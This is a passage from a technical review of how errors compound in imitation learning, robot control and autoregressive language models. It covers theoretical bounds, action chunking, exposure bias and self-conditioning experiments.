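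The researchers attribute this to longer bracket sequences needing a more complicated policy, which makes ln|Π| grow with T. As a rough measure of complexity, they multiplied the sizes of the expert's weight matrices. The logarithm of this product grew with length, much more for the brackets than for the car. This fits the explanation, but the evidence is indirect because weight size is only a proxy for how hard a policy is to learn.

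Based on their theory, Foster and colleagues expect that when language models get worse with length, the cause is more likely difficulty in learning the distribution well than next-token prediction itself. That difficulty could come from the architecture, the data or the optimization. LeCun's formula uses a fixed error rate per token, whereas in the realizable case with fixed complexity, the bound on the chance of ever leaving the expert's path does not grow with sequence length. The chance per token of a first departure must therefore fall as the sequences in training and use get longer.

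### Low total regret and quality at each step

Late steps can be worse than early ones even when the total cost of a run is bounded. Suppose the learner leaves the expert's path in 1% of 100-step runs, at a random step, and errs at every step from then on. Its error rate across runs rises from 0.01% at step 1 to 1% at step 100. The regret is about 0.5, which is within the limit Rq, here equal to 1.

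The horizon-free result also compares different learners. Under this result, a learner trained on n recordings of 100 turns can do as well as one trained on n recordings of 10 turns, but the result does not compare turn 10 with turn 100 of the same conversation.

Still, q limits how far quality can fall, because at any step the learner can do worse than a deterministic expert only in runs where the two have already disagreed. If the assistant's quality, scored from 0 to 1 per turn, drops by 0.1 between the early and late turns while the agent's stays level, the assistant must depart from the agent in at least 10% of conversations. In a realizable problem with plenty of recordings, q would be far below 10%.

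### When no policy in the class matches the expert

Many learners can't copy their expert everywhere, however much they train. *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) gives examples such as cars that can't recognize hand gestures at an intersection and robots whose bodies can't reproduce human movements. Better optimization and more recordings reduce other kinds of error, but not this one. A small language model that learns from a much larger one probably has the same limitation.

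Spencer and colleagues divide imitation problems into three regimes, assuming unlimited recordings so that finite data plays no part.

The *easy* regime is the realizable one, where training drives the error rate to zero and leaves no errors to compound. The researchers found that popular benchmarks fall in this regime. With only 25 recorded runs, behavior cloning scored 5,349 on Walker2d, against the expert's 5,496, and it slightly outscored the expert on HalfCheetah, another simulated runner. It did worse on the four-legged Ant, scoring 3,353 against the expert's 4,186, though scores there varied widely. The researchers conclude that such benchmarks are too easy to reveal compounding error. The flat Walker2d results above are therefore weak evidence about harder tasks.

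In the *hard* regime, the problem is misspecified, so the learner is bound to make some mistakes, and these lead to states that the expert never visits and no recording covers. Regret can then grow quadratically with sequence length, even with unlimited recordings.

The *Goldilocks* regime lies in between. The problem is misspecified, but the expert visits every state the learner reaches, if only occasionally. The earlier bound TCuε applies, where C is an upper limit on the ratio of the learner's visit frequency to the expert's in any state. For a fixed C, the bound is linear in T. Spencer and colleagues suspect that many real problems are of this kind. They show that a learner with a simulator can remove the factor C without querying the expert again, by giving more weight to the recorded states that it visits often.

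Policies that learn to repeat their last action, like the network in the earlier braking example, show how large C can be. Several research groups have reported this behavior in self-driving systems. In a simple version, suppose a traffic light changes every 100 steps on average, and the driver brakes on red and drives on green. The learner's camera can't make out the light, but the learner receives its last action as input.

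The learner does best on the recordings by repeating the last action, which is wrong only when the light changes, or 1% of the time. On the road, it sets off on green and never brakes, so it is wrong whenever the light is red, which is half the time. The driver is at a red light with "drive" as the last action in 0.5% of steps, while the learner is in that situation in 50%, so C is 100. If every disagreement costs 1, the bound TCuε equals T, and the true cost is about T/2. The learner's behavior gets sharply worse at the first red light but doesn't deteriorate further.

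If the camera could see the light, whole-run training would easily reject this policy. The policy is 99% accurate per step, but the chance that it agrees with an entire recording of 1,000 steps is about 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or 1 in 23,000. This supports Spencer and colleagues against other researchers who had blamed the failure on a confusion between causes and correlations. Spencer and colleagues argue that behavior cloning finds the right rule when the learner can observe everything relevant and has enough varied data, so the failure comes from limited data or from misspecification.

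### The approximation factor

In a misspecified problem, a fair standard for the learner is the best policy in its class. Rohatgi and colleagues measure how close a method comes to that standard with an *approximation factor*:

D² of the learned policy ≤ approximation factor × smallest D² in the class + a term that vanishes as n grows.

Both distances are from the expert's distribution over whole runs. For any quality score between 0 and 1, a policy's average score differs from the expert's by at most D. If the best policy in the class has D² = 0.0001, then D = 0.01 and its average score is within 1 percentage point of the expert's. With an approximation factor of 100, the learned policy may have D² = 0.01, so its average score is only guaranteed to be within 10 points.

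A constant factor is possible in principle at any horizon. Rohatgi and colleagues obtain one with the *ρ-estimator*, a statistical method that compares policies in pairs and picks the one that does best in its least favorable comparison. Each recorded run adds a score between −1 and 1 to a comparison, so no single run can dominate. But the method has to search over pairs of policies using whole runs, which is impractical for large models.

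The logarithmic loss has no such cap, so one run to which the model assigns near-zero probability can outweigh many others. Even when all token probabilities are moderate, the approximation factor can grow in proportion to T.

### An example with no drift at all

*Square-Root Error Amplification in Proper Autoregressive Learning* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) gives a small example of this growth. A model writes T tokens, each 0 or 1, and has one adjustable parameter, θ, between 0 and 1. In a rare context, which comes up one time in T, the expert writes only 1s, and the model writes a 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)). In the common context, the expert flips a fair coin for each token, and the model writes a 1 with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ/√T)).

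For T = 100, the two extreme settings compare as follows:

| | θ = 0 | θ = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of a 1 in the rare context (expert: 1) | 0.50 | 0.73 |
| Probability of a 1 in the common context (expert: 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.525 |
| Loss per sequence, rare context | 69.3 | 31.3 |
| Loss per sequence, common context | 69.31 | 69.44 |
| Average loss over both contexts | 69.31 | 69.06 |
| D² from the expert | 0.02 | 0.08 |

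With θ = 0, the model is perfect in 99% of cases and fails in the rest. With θ = 1, it still fails in the rare context, because the chance of writing 100 ones in a row is less than one in a trillion. But its loss there is lower by 38, and even weighted by that context's 1% frequency, this reduction outweighs the small increase in the common context. Training with unlimited data and perfect optimization therefore yields θ = 1.

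The drawback is a slight bias in the common context, where the model writes an average of 52.5 ones per 100 tokens instead of 50. This shift of half a standard deviation can lower a suitable quality score by about 20 percentage points, compared with at most 1 point for θ = 0. The approximation factor is about 4 at T = 100 and about 300 at T = 10,000.

The damage comes from summing the loss over a long sequence, which gives the rare context far more influence on θ than its frequency warrants. Covariate shift is not involved, because the model's probabilities don't depend on the tokens it has already written, so its earlier output can't cause later errors. Showing the model its own sequences during training would therefore not reveal any new situations where it needs correction.

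### Can another training method do better?

Changing the per-token loss alone doesn't guarantee a better factor. Rohatgi and colleagues prove that any method that chooses the policy one step at a time has a factor at least proportional to T in the worst case, even with unlimited data. The result covers every objective that sums a separate loss for each step, as long as each step has its own parameters. It also covers some interactive methods.

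This result has limited practical importance. The proof uses a policy class without parameter sharing, in which the best policy's error is only 2^(−T). At T = 30 that is about one in a billion, so multiplying it by 30 has no visible effect. The example with θ involves a shared parameter and a noticeable drop in quality, but it applies only to the logarithmic loss.

Jiang and colleagues have worked out how small an approximation factor an efficient method can achieve for one family of models. In a *binary autoregressive linear model*, every token is 0 or 1, and its probability depends on a weighted sum of known features of the context and the text so far. The same d weights apply at every position, and the weights and features stay within fixed bounds. A *proper* learner must return one such set of weights. Their proper learner runs in polynomial time, meaning that its running time grows no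 faster than a fixed power of the problem's size. Its approximation factor is at most a constant times √T or d, whichever is smaller. Ignoring constants, the factor for a sequence of 10,000 tokens is at most 100, whereas a factor proportional to T would be 10,000.

When d is larger than √T, the learner reduces the influence of sequences that would change the weights unusually much, like those from the rare context above. It also adds back a small multiple, τ, of the ordinary training signal, which it needs to keep moving toward a good solution. One part of the remaining error grows with 1/τ and another with τT. They balance at τ = 1/√T, where each is proportional to √T.

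Jiang and colleagues also prove that no efficient proper learner can improve on the square root for all values of d. The proof assumes NP ⊄ BPP, the widely held belief that some puzzles with easily checked solutions have no fast algorithm, even with random choices. They turn such a puzzle into a learning problem. If the puzzle has a solution, some set of weights fits the expert with an error of order 1/√T. If the puzzle is far from solvable, every set of weights has an error that does not shrink as T grows. An efficient learner with a factor well below √T could tell these cases apart and so solve the puzzle.

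The lower bound holds T fixed and lets d grow, so a better factor may be possible when d is much smaller than √T. The bound extends to learners that draw weights at random for each sequence, independently of the context, but not to learners that can return other kinds of model. For those, Rohatgi and colleagues prove a weaker result that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, rules out only factors that grow more slowly than any power of T. Neither paper resolves the question for transformers, which learn their features instead of receiving them in advance.

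### Measuring the same error another way

The growth of the approximation factor also depends on how one measures error. Xu, Yuan and Zhan (2026), in *Autoregressive Learning in Joint KL*, use the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence* between whole sequences,

KL(P, Q) = Σ P(x) ln(P(x)/Q(x)),

where P is the expert's distribution and Q the model's. This is the model's average loss on the expert's sequences minus the lowest loss that any model could have. The KL divergence of a whole sequence is exactly the sum of the divergences at each step, measured on the expert's prefixes, so next-token training minimizes it directly.

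By this measure, the approximation factor of ordinary training doesn't grow with T, provided there is a limit on how improbable the model can make any token compared with the expert. Length instead affects the error from finite data, which grows in proportion to T ln|Π|/n, even with shared parameters. Xu and colleagues prove that this growth is unavoidable, but they prefer it to a growing approximation factor because more recordings can reduce the finite-data error. They call the linear factor found with the Hellinger distance "metric-induced".

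The choice of measure doesn't change the text that the model writes, though. In the example with θ and T = 100, the KL divergence is 0.69 for θ = 0 and 0.44 for θ = 1. Training therefore finds the better setting by this measure, but that setting still makes the model do badly in the common context. The smallest KL divergence in a class can also grow with T. If the best model adds 0.01 to the divergence at each step, the total is 1 after 100 steps, and any constant multiple of that total grows with T too.

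A low KL divergence guarantees good quality, because the average of any score between 0 and 1 can fall short of the expert's by at most √(KL/2). A moderate KL divergence is much less informative. For θ = 0, for example, this limit is 59 percentage points, although the true shortfall is at most 1 percentage point. A developer who compared the two settings by their loss on held-out sequences would pick θ = 1.

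## Physical control, where small deviations can grow exponentially

The horizon-free guarantee for the logarithmic loss depends on q, the chance that the learner ever disagrees with the expert. For a robot, q is 1. If the expert turns a wheel by 3.014 degrees, a network may turn it by 3.016, and more training brings the two angles closer without making them equal. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) gives a simple case where the right action is an unknown function of one number between 0 and 1. With n examples, the typical error falls to about 1/n, but the chance of an exact match stays at zero.

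An error of 0.002 degrees does no harm by itself. What matters is whether the following steps shrink the resulting deviation or magnify it.

### Growth in one dimension

Let zₜ be a car's distance from the expert's path after t steps, in millimeters. Suppose each step multiplies the existing deviation by a factor a, and the learner's imprecise steering adds one more millimeter:

zₜ₊₁ = a·zₜ + 1.

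A car that starts on the path is then 1 + a + a² + … + a^(T−1) millimeters away from it after T steps.

| Steps (T) | a = 0.9 | a = 1 | a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6.5 mm | 10 mm | 16 mm |
| 50 | 9.9 mm | 50 mm | 1.2 m |
| 100 | 10 mm | 100 mm | 138 m |

With a = 0.9, old deviations fade and the total never passes 10 mm. With a = 1.1, the total grows exponentially until the car hits something. This doesn't contradict the quadratic bound T²ε, which is uninformative here because ε is 1.

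The factor a depends on the physics and the policy. Suppose a deviation x would become b·x after one step without correction, and the policy adds k·x. Then a = b + k. With b = 1.1, an expert who responds with k = −0.5 reduces the factor to 0.6. With b = 0.9, the car would drift back to the path unaided, but a learner with k = 0.3 raises the factor to 1.2. Recordings of an expert who stays on the path may contain little information about k.

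### The exponential lower bound

Simchowitz and colleagues prove that a learner's small errors can grow exponentially even in systems where the effect of any disturbance fades exponentially, both without feedback and under the expert's control. They assume deterministic dynamics that the learner doesn't know, and a deterministic expert whose actions vary smoothly with the state. The proof covers learners whose policies are also smooth and respond only to the current state, with any randomness being the same in every state.

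Under these assumptions, there is a family of problems in which n recordings are enough to reduce the error on the expert's states to a small εₙ. Yet for every learning method that returns such a policy, at least one problem in the family has an extra cost of at least a constant times 1.05^T·εₙ, up to a cap that doesn't depend on T. At T = 100, 1.05^T is about 130. The theorem restricts only the policy, so it also covers methods that use the recordings differently from behavior cloning.

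The proof centers on a pair of systems that the learner can't tell apart. Each has two coordinates, x₁ and x₂, and the relevant recordings contain only states with x₁ = 0. With one choice of the proof's adjustable parameter, x₁ in system A would grow by a factor of 1.5 per step on its own, but its interaction with x₂ prevents this growth. In system B, each step multiplies x₁ by −0.875. Both experts respond to x₂ in the same way, and their response cancels the influence of x₂ on x₁.

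A learner that copies this response also removes what kept x₁ from growing. If k is the learner's own response to x₁, each step multiplies x₁ by 1.5 + k in system A and by −0.875 + k in system B. Deviations shrink in A only if k is between −2.5 and −0.5, and in B only if k is between −0.125 and 1.875, so no value of k works for both. With the best compromise, k = −0.3125, x₁ still grows in magnitude by 19% per step in either system, so 1 mm becomes 31 mm after 20 steps. The initial deviation comes from another part of the state space, where the expert follows a curve that the learner can only approximate.

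If the system is unstable without control, the bound rises to 2^T·εₙ, again up to a cap. It holds for every kind of policy, including random policies and those with memory. This version requires many state dimensions, at least 43 for T = 100.

For stable systems, the restriction to simple policies matters. Suppose each step multiplies x by either 1.1 or −1.1, and the learner doesn't know which. No policy that always adds the same multiple of x works for both signs. A policy that alternates between adding 1.1x and subtracting it brings x to exactly zero within two steps. The size of x increases at most once along the way, by a factor of 2.2.

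### Whose stability matters

If a system is stable, a fixed sequence of actions is safe because any disturbance fades while the sequence plays out, but a learner's reactions may still be unsafe. In a simulation of their difficult system, Simchowitz and colleagues found that random actions outperformed every learned policy. Behavior cloning even performed worse in use as training went on, while its error on held-out recordings fell.

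Stability under the expert, the continuous counterpart of recoverability, guarantees that the expert can recover from a push. It doesn't cover what happens when the learner stays in control after the push.

Small deviations don't grow exponentially if the system is stable when the learner controls it. Suppose each deviation shrinks to a fraction ρ of its size at every step, and the learner's action changes by at most L times any change in the state. The extra cost is then at most (2 + L)/(1 − ρ) times the learner's total error on the expert's states. With ρ = 0.9 and L = 1, this multiplier is 30 for any number of steps. But checking whether the learner meets the stability condition requires knowing the system's dynamics.

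### Committing to several actions at once

Most modern robot policies use *action chunking*. The policy plans k actions from a single observation, carries out some or all of them without new observations, and then plans again. Zhang, Pfrommer and colleagues (2025) prove in *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* that chunking can prevent errors from growing exponentially if the system is stable by itself, even though control engineers usually warn against acting without feedback.

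Suppose the learner's reaction to a deviation can make it five times larger, while the system shrinks any deviation by 20% per step. A learner that reacts at every step may multiply the deviation by 5 × 0.8 = 4 per step. If it commits to chunks of eight actions and reacts only between chunks, the factor is 5 × 0.8⁸, or about 0.84, per chunk, and deviations fade. The necessary chunk length grows only logarithmically with the size of the learner's overreaction. Zhang and colleagues show that with long enough chunks, the squared deviation over a whole run is at most a constant times the squared error on the expert's recordings, however long the run is. They also require each chunk to be one that a stable policy would produce in some internal model of the system, though the model may be inaccurate.

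They tested this on Tool Hang, a simulated task that requires precise insertion, with 100 recordings from a deterministic expert and full state information. Executing slightly longer chunks raised the success rate sharply, but predicting long chunks and using only the first action helped much less. In HalfCheetah, which has no low-level controller to keep the runner stable, chunking made performance far worse. Both results fit the theory.

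Later experiments suggest that stability is only part of the explanation. *Why Does Action Chunking Improve Behavioral Cloning Performance in Robotic Control?* (Lazzati, Stachowicz and colleagues, 2026) compared chunking with policies that choose a new action at every step but base it on a delayed observation. The delay was either fixed or drawn at random at each step.

| Success rate | Libero-90 (90 tasks) | Tool Hang |
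|---|---|---|
| Current observation, one action at a time | 68.9% | 28.0% |
| Action chunks | 89.2% | 75.2% |
| Fixed delay | 94.0% | 51.6% |
| Random delay | 93.6% | 71.8% |

A delay can limit growth because the older observation comes from a time when the run had strayed less. Lazzati and colleagues assume that the system doesn't magnify deviations by itself and that the policy's reaction is at most as large as the deviation. Reacting at every step can then double the deviation each time, which multiplies it by 1,024 over ten steps. If all ten actions depend on one observation, each adds at most the original deviation, so the total is at most 11 times as large. They prove that, over T steps, fixed delays and chunks of length k have the same upper bound, of order (k + 1)^(T/k) instead of 2^T.

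Some of the benefit is unrelated to growing deviations. People who demonstrate opening a drawer often pause once they have gripped the handle. The current image alone doesn't show how long the pause has lasted, but a policy given an older image can learn when to move. Lazzati and colleagues also argue that a chunking policy works like a group of predictors with different delays, which would explain why random delays do better than a fixed one on Tool Hang. Random delays again matched or beat chunking on a real robot arm, in tests with three tasks, 50 demonstrations per task and 50 trials per method.

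In *Measuring the Stability Assumption Behind Action Chunking*, Goyal (2026) tested whether robots meet the stability condition in twelve simulated manipulation tasks. Goyal added an error of typical size to one action, replayed the remaining actions unchanged, and fitted a growth rate to the deviation over 24 steps. The deviation clearly shrank by half or more in 0% to 5.5% of states and clearly doubled or more in 3% to 31%, depending on the task and the source of the states. In the rest, the change was smaller or its direction was uncertain.

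Most of the growth came early. The deviation at least doubled over the first eight steps in 40% to 85% of states, then tended to level off. This contradicts the assumption that deviations shrink steadily, but it doesn't support sustained exponential growth. Letting the policy replan at every step often stopped clear growth but rarely made the deviation shrink. Each test added only one error, so the results don't show how errors from successive steps combine.

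### Recording how the expert recovers

Simchowitz and colleagues also prove that plain behavior cloning avoids exponential error growth if the expert's states are spread widely enough around the path and the expert keeps the system stable. Zhang and colleagues create this spread by adding random noise to the expert's actions as the robot executes them, while recording the actions the expert intended. The training data therefore pairs slightly wrong positions with the right response, much as ALVINN's shifted images did.

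The noise doesn't have to cover every direction equally. The system magnifies some disturbances more than others, so the noisy runs spread furthest in the directions where the learner's own errors would grow fastest. For smooth systems that the expert keeps stable, Zhang and colleagues prove that the squared deviation then grows at most linearly with T, even if the system is unstable by itself. Their method mixes noisy runs with clean ones because noisy runs alone can drift away from the path the learner should follow.

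In HalfCheetah, each action is six numbers between −1 and 1, and the largest noise shifted each number by about 0.4. At this noise level, training on the intended actions improved performance, while training on the noisy actions severely harmed it. The method did about as well as DAgger, even though all its data was collected before training.

### Adding stability to the loss

*Stable-BC* (Mehta, Ciftci and colleagues, 2024) leaves the recordings unchanged and adds a penalty to the training loss instead. Near each recorded state, it approximates the change in a small deviation z by dz/dt = Az, where the matrix A combines the physics with the policy's reactions. Deviations fade if all eigenvalues of A have negative real parts. The loss is therefore the squared error of the action plus a constant times the sum of any positive real parts of these eigenvalues. In one dimension, A is a single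 number, and the penalty applies only when that number is positive.

Computing A requires a model of the dynamics, which the learner lacks in the exponential lower bound. When only the robot's own dynamics are known, Mehta and colleagues penalize both instability in its motion and the dependence of that motion on its surroundings. Too large a penalty would teach an air-hockey robot to ignore the puck. Their bound on the robot's deviation in this case also grows exponentially with time, so it guarantees little over long runs. However, a tighter bound earlier in their derivation levels off when the robot's own motion is stable.

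The researchers tested this version on a real robot arm. Ten people each controlled the arm for about two and a half minutes, hitting a puck against the far side of a table. The researchers then trained policies on 15, 60 and 120 seconds of each person's play and ran each policy ten times, counting consecutive hits up to a maximum of 25. The penalty significantly increased the number of hits at all three amounts of data (overall F(1,9) = 19.03, p < 0.05). With 1,200 seconds of pooled data, policies trained with and without the penalty did about equally well, so here the penalty made up for limited data but didn't raise the best achievable performance.

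### Noise from training itself

Two nearly identical policies can also perform very differently. In *Butterfly Effects of SGD Noise*, Block, Foster and colleagues (2023) trained networks to imitate an expert in Walker2d, using 1,000 recordings of 1,000 steps each. They deliberately made the problem easy by using a deterministic expert, deterministic physics and networks that could represent the expert's policy. The loss on held-out recordings fell smoothly during training, but the total reward when the networks controlled the walker varied widely, even from one training update to the next.

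Each update uses a small random batch of examples, which adds a little randomness to the weights. The loss barely changes, but over 1,000 steps the walker's motion can magnify the difference until the walker falls. Block and colleagues tried 278 variations of the setup. Larger networks, standard regularization and even fresh recordings at every update didn't stop the swings. Smaller update steps and larger batches reduced them, but made training much slower or more computationally demanding.

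One remedy that took little extra compute was to keep a running average of the weights. After each update, the averaged weights become (1 − γ) times their old value plus γ times the new weights. With γ = 0.01, this averages over roughly the last 100 updates, which cancels much of the random movement. Averaging greatly reduced the swings in the walker's performance and didn't lower performance in any setup tested.

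Walker2d is also one of the tasks where Foster and colleagues found that regret didn't grow with the horizon. Their finding is about longer runs, so it is compatible with the one about neighboring versions of the same network. But a comparison that uses only one saved version of each policy may partly reflect which point in training the researcher picked.

Block and colleagues saw similar sensitivity in a 270-million-parameter language model trained on simple children's stories. They gave successive versions of the model the same opening and always chose the most probable next token. In the story generated after update 15,035, a boy and his dog fought over a ball, but after update 15,036 they shared it. Weight averaging again stabilized training and gave the lowest loss on held-out text. The researchers measured how much the continuations differed but not their quality. Both versions of the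 story are coherent, so a small change to a language model can produce a very different text without making it worse.

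## Whether a language model's own text leads it astray

When a language model writes a wrong word, the word stays in the context and becomes part of the input for every later word. Researchers have argued since 2015 about how much harm this does. In early studies, they examined whether ordinary prose gets worse as a model continues its own text. More recently, they have used tasks with right answers, which let them insert a known share of mistakes into the history and count how many more the model makes.

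### The dispute over exposure bias

Bengio, Vinyals and colleagues (2015), in *Scheduled Sampling for Sequence Prediction with Recurrent Neural Networks*, argued that an early mistake can lead a model into states it never encountered in training, where it quickly makes more mistakes. A few months later, Ranzato, Chopra and colleagues (2015), in *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks*, named this mismatch between training and generation exposure bias and wrote that errors "will quickly accumulate".

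Both papers proposed new training methods and reported better output, but neither measured whether errors accumulate, so their evidence is indirect at best. When Bengio and colleagues mixed the model's own words into its training inputs, a score for image captions rose from 28.8 to 30.6. Mixing in random words instead raised it to 29.2, so perhaps a fifth of the gain was unrelated to the model's own mistakes. Ranzato and colleagues changed the training inputs and the training objective together, so their gains could have come from either.

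He, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *Quantifying Exposure Bias for Open-ended Language Generation*, tested the claim more directly. If a model's own text makes its later output worse, giving it human text to continue should make that output better. They trained a transformer on Wikipedia articles and gave it the first 20 tokens of an article it had not seen, followed by a *prefix* of 20 to 60 tokens. The prefix was either the article's real continuation or the model's own. They scored the 20 tokens the model wrote after the prefix.

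Human prefixes improved the automatic scores by about 1% at most, and the advantage did not grow with the length of the prefix. Human raters saw almost no difference in quality. On a scale from 0 to 5, they gave the new text 3.74 after human prefixes and 3.72 after the model's own when the prefixes were 20 tokens long, and 3.61 and 3.59 when they were 60 tokens long. The gap in how well the new text fitted the prefix was larger, at 0.11 to 0.13 points, but it also changed little with prefix length.

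The model could also recover from damage. When the words of the human prefix were shuffled, one quality score was 6% worse after 20 shuffled tokens and 10% worse after 60, so this artificial damage did grow with length. But the loss shrank as the model wrote more of its own text after the shuffled part. He et al. concluded that a model's own text normally stays within its "comfort zone". They also argued that training does little to make a model favor openings that it continues badly, because common openings are both the most likely in its output and the best learned. They conceded that a model that ignored its context entirely would pass their test.

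Arora, El Asri and colleagues (2022), in *Why Exposure Bias Matters*, replied with a measure from imitation learning. Let ε be the model's average error per token on the expert's text, and R(l) its total error over the first l tokens when it continues its own text. If the model's own text did no harm, R(l) would equal l·ε. The excess error is therefore

R(l)/(l·ε) − 1.

The expert was a version of GPT-2 further trained on Wikipedia, and the learner was the ordinary GPT-2 with 117 million parameters. The error at each token was the KL divergence between the two models' predictions. The learner continued 20,000 prompts of 50 tokens each, up to a length of 512 tokens.

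| How the learner picked each token | Excess error | Repetition of four-token phrases (0 to 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Beam search (keeps the five best candidate texts) | 70% | 0.81 |
| Always the most probable token | 61% | 0.90 |
| Sampling from the most probable tokens that together hold 94% of the probability | 49% | 0.22 |
| Plain sampling | 39% | 0.19 |
| Sampling from the 100 most probable tokens | 35% | 0.17 |
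| Sampling with extra randomness | 25% | 0.16 |

Human text scored 0.03 on the repetition measure. When the model always took the most probable token, it repeated itself in loops, for example with a sentence about the breaking of a naval blockade on 23 December.

The excess grew almost linearly with length, so total error grew faster than length. Arora and colleagues call this growth near-quadratic, which overstates it. With an excess of 61%, total error is 1.61 times the linear bound, whereas the quadratic bound at 512 tokens is 512 times the linear one. If the excess rises linearly from zero to 61%, doubling the length from 256 to 512 tokens multiplies total error by about 2.5, compared with 4 under quadratic growth.

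All six rows come from the same model, so its error on the expert's text is the same in each, and the loss on held-out text can't be used to distinguish them. Across text lengths, that loss correlated at 0.9997 with the error per token on the expert's text, but at only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text. The link between excess error and repetition is weaker evidence, because a rule for picking tokens can cause loops directly.

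The two groups' results are closer than their conclusions. He and colleagues mainly used plain sampling and looked at most about 100 tokens ahead. If the 39% excess for plain sampling also grew linearly from zero, it would be under 5% over the first 60 tokens. A few confident mistakes can dominate the KL divergence, but they have less effect on the scores He and colleagues used, which compare short stretches of text. Both sets of results are consistent with a slow decline that matters over pages but not over a sentence. Both groups used small models that are now old, and in November 2026 Jiang and colleagues still described the practical importance of exposure bias as debated.

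### Inheriting a mistake and making new ones

A calculation usually has only one correct continuation, which is rare in prose, and an early mistake can make later answers wrong. In *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026), a model with 4 billion parameters finished mathematics solutions that a model with 0.6 billion had begun. The more the smaller model had written, the closer the larger model's accuracy fell to the smaller one's. Final-answer accuracy doesn't show whether the larger model reasoned correctly from a wrong intermediate result or reasoned worse because the text it was continuing was poor.

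Language models often build on their own earlier mistakes. *LongDS-Bench* (2026), a test of long data analyses, sorts wrong answers by cause. Errors specific to long tasks made up 52% of GPT-5.4's failures and 69% of Kimi-K2.6's. In the largest group of these errors, the step itself was correct but used a wrong result from an earlier turn. An AI model assigned the causes, and human checks agreed with it fairly well.

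*Self-conditioning* is a separate effect in which a model's earlier errors make new ones more likely. Measuring it requires a score that doesn't count mistakes carried over from earlier steps.

### The running-sum experiment

Sinha and colleagues built a task in which every step is easy. The prompt contains a dictionary of 100 five-letter words, each with a whole number between −99 and 99. Each turn supplies one word, and the model replies with only the running total. If the first two words are "alarm" (88) and "coach" (−31), the correct replies are 88 and 57. The words arrive in order and the dictionary stays in view, so the model doesn't need to plan or use outside knowledge.

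A turn counts as correct if the model changes its previous total by the right amount, even if that total was wrong, so any fall in this score reflects new mistakes. For example, if the model writes 58 instead of 57 and the next word is "doubt", worth −64, then −6 counts as correct.

The researchers ran Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, 100 times each. All except the two smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But by turn 15, more than half the runs of the best model, Qwen3-32B, contained at least one mistake, which implies an average error rate of roughly 4.5% per turn. Accuracy per turn kept falling during the runs, though larger models stayed accurate for longer.

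The models did each task, looking up words or adding pairs of numbers, almost perfectly on its own over long runs. When they received the numbers directly and only had to keep a running total, their accuracy declined slowly. It declined faster when they also had to look up each number.

To find out why accuracy fell, Sinha and colleagues edited the history. They replaced the model's earlier replies with artificial ones in the same format, a chosen share of which were wrong, and then measured accuracy at turn 100. This splits the loss into two parts:

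- **Loss with a correct history:** accuracy at turn 1 minus accuracy at turn 100 when all earlier replies are correct.
- **Loss added by errors:** accuracy at turn 100 after a correct history minus accuracy at turn 100 after a history with errors.

Both parts were above zero in the Qwen3 and Gemma3 models. Even when every earlier reply was correct, accuracy was lower at turn 100 than at the start. The researchers attribute this to the length of the text, but the totals have also typically grown to several hundred by then, which makes the additions a little harder. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong replies in the history rose, even though the history stayed the same length.

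### What changed the effect

Larger models lost less accuracy when the history was correct. Kimi-K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, each with more than 200 billion parameters, were nearly perfect at turn 100 when all earlier replies were right. Their accuracy still fell as the share of wrong replies rose. Sinha and colleagues conclude that size doesn't reduce self-conditioning, and in one graph's caption they state that size increases it. But a model that starts near 100% has more accuracy to lose, so a steeper fall doesn't prove that it is more sensitive to errors.

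Reasoning before answering made the largest difference. With reasoning switched on, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate at turn 100 whatever share of the earlier replies was wrong, even when all of them were. Sinha and colleagues offer two explanations. The first is that these models had been trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards correct answers instead of likely text. The second is that the software deleted the reasoning from earlier turns, so the models reasoned afresh at each turn, and the remaining reasoning did not refer to earlier answers. The experiment doesn't show which explanation is right.

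Asking ordinary Gemma3 models to work step by step did not stop them from getting worse after a history with errors, even when the researchers wrote matching worked steps for the wrong answers. This test is harder to interpret because a worked step can fail at the lookup or at the addition, and the researchers had to choose where to put each mistake.

Telling the models to check earlier totals gave mixed results. Gemma3 models improved at first, but the checks used up their context window and accuracy then collapsed sooner. The Qwen3 reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the check.

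Gemma3-12B stayed accurate for longer when only the most recent turns were kept in its context, and keeping fewer turns helped more. A running sum suits this method unusually well because each total depends only on the previous total and the new word. With an airline assistant, the same method might remove the turn in which the customer said which flight they wanted. Dropping old turns also removes earlier errors and shortens the context at the same time, so the improvement doesn't show whether the errors or the length had reduced accuracy.

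These results come from models released by 2025. Sinha and colleagues also tested GPT-5, but only on how many additions it could carry out in one reply (2,176), not on an edited history.

They also looked for this pattern in failed runs of AI agents. They counted runs in which an agent kept repeating an earlier mistake, and judged that something like self-conditioning appeared in about 20% of failures on GAIA (questions for general assistants), 33% on WebShop (a simulated online shop) and 48% on ALFWorld (household tasks in text form). They acknowledge that judging single steps in such tasks is subjective. An agent may also repeat a mistake because it never had the ability to solve the task.

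### Different parts of a task fail differently

A single score per turn can hide several kinds of decline. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, Serval (2026) gave Qwen3-8B, without reasoning, a ledger of 400 records, each with a short code, two numbers and a random string. The model had to number each record, copy the code and the string, and add the two numbers, or report a duplicate if the code had appeared before. The model's own replies, including its mistakes, stayed in its history. Serval scored each part of the reply separately over 20 runs.

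| Part of the task | First 200 steps | Last 200 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Recognizing duplicates | 0.19% errors per step | 1.1% errors per step |
| Copying the code and adding | About 0.4% | About the same, though a doubling is possible |
| Counting the records | No errors | No errors |

The first two rows show the chance of a first error of that kind at each step. Duplicates became harder partly because of the design, since a code can recur after 300 steps only once 300 steps have passed. For codes that recurred after 5 or 40 steps, the model got no worse, missing 7 of 120 in the first half and 4 of 100 in the second. It did worse on longer gaps, and it reported new codes as duplicates more often, once in 3,860 new codes in the first half and 39 times in 3,740 in the second.

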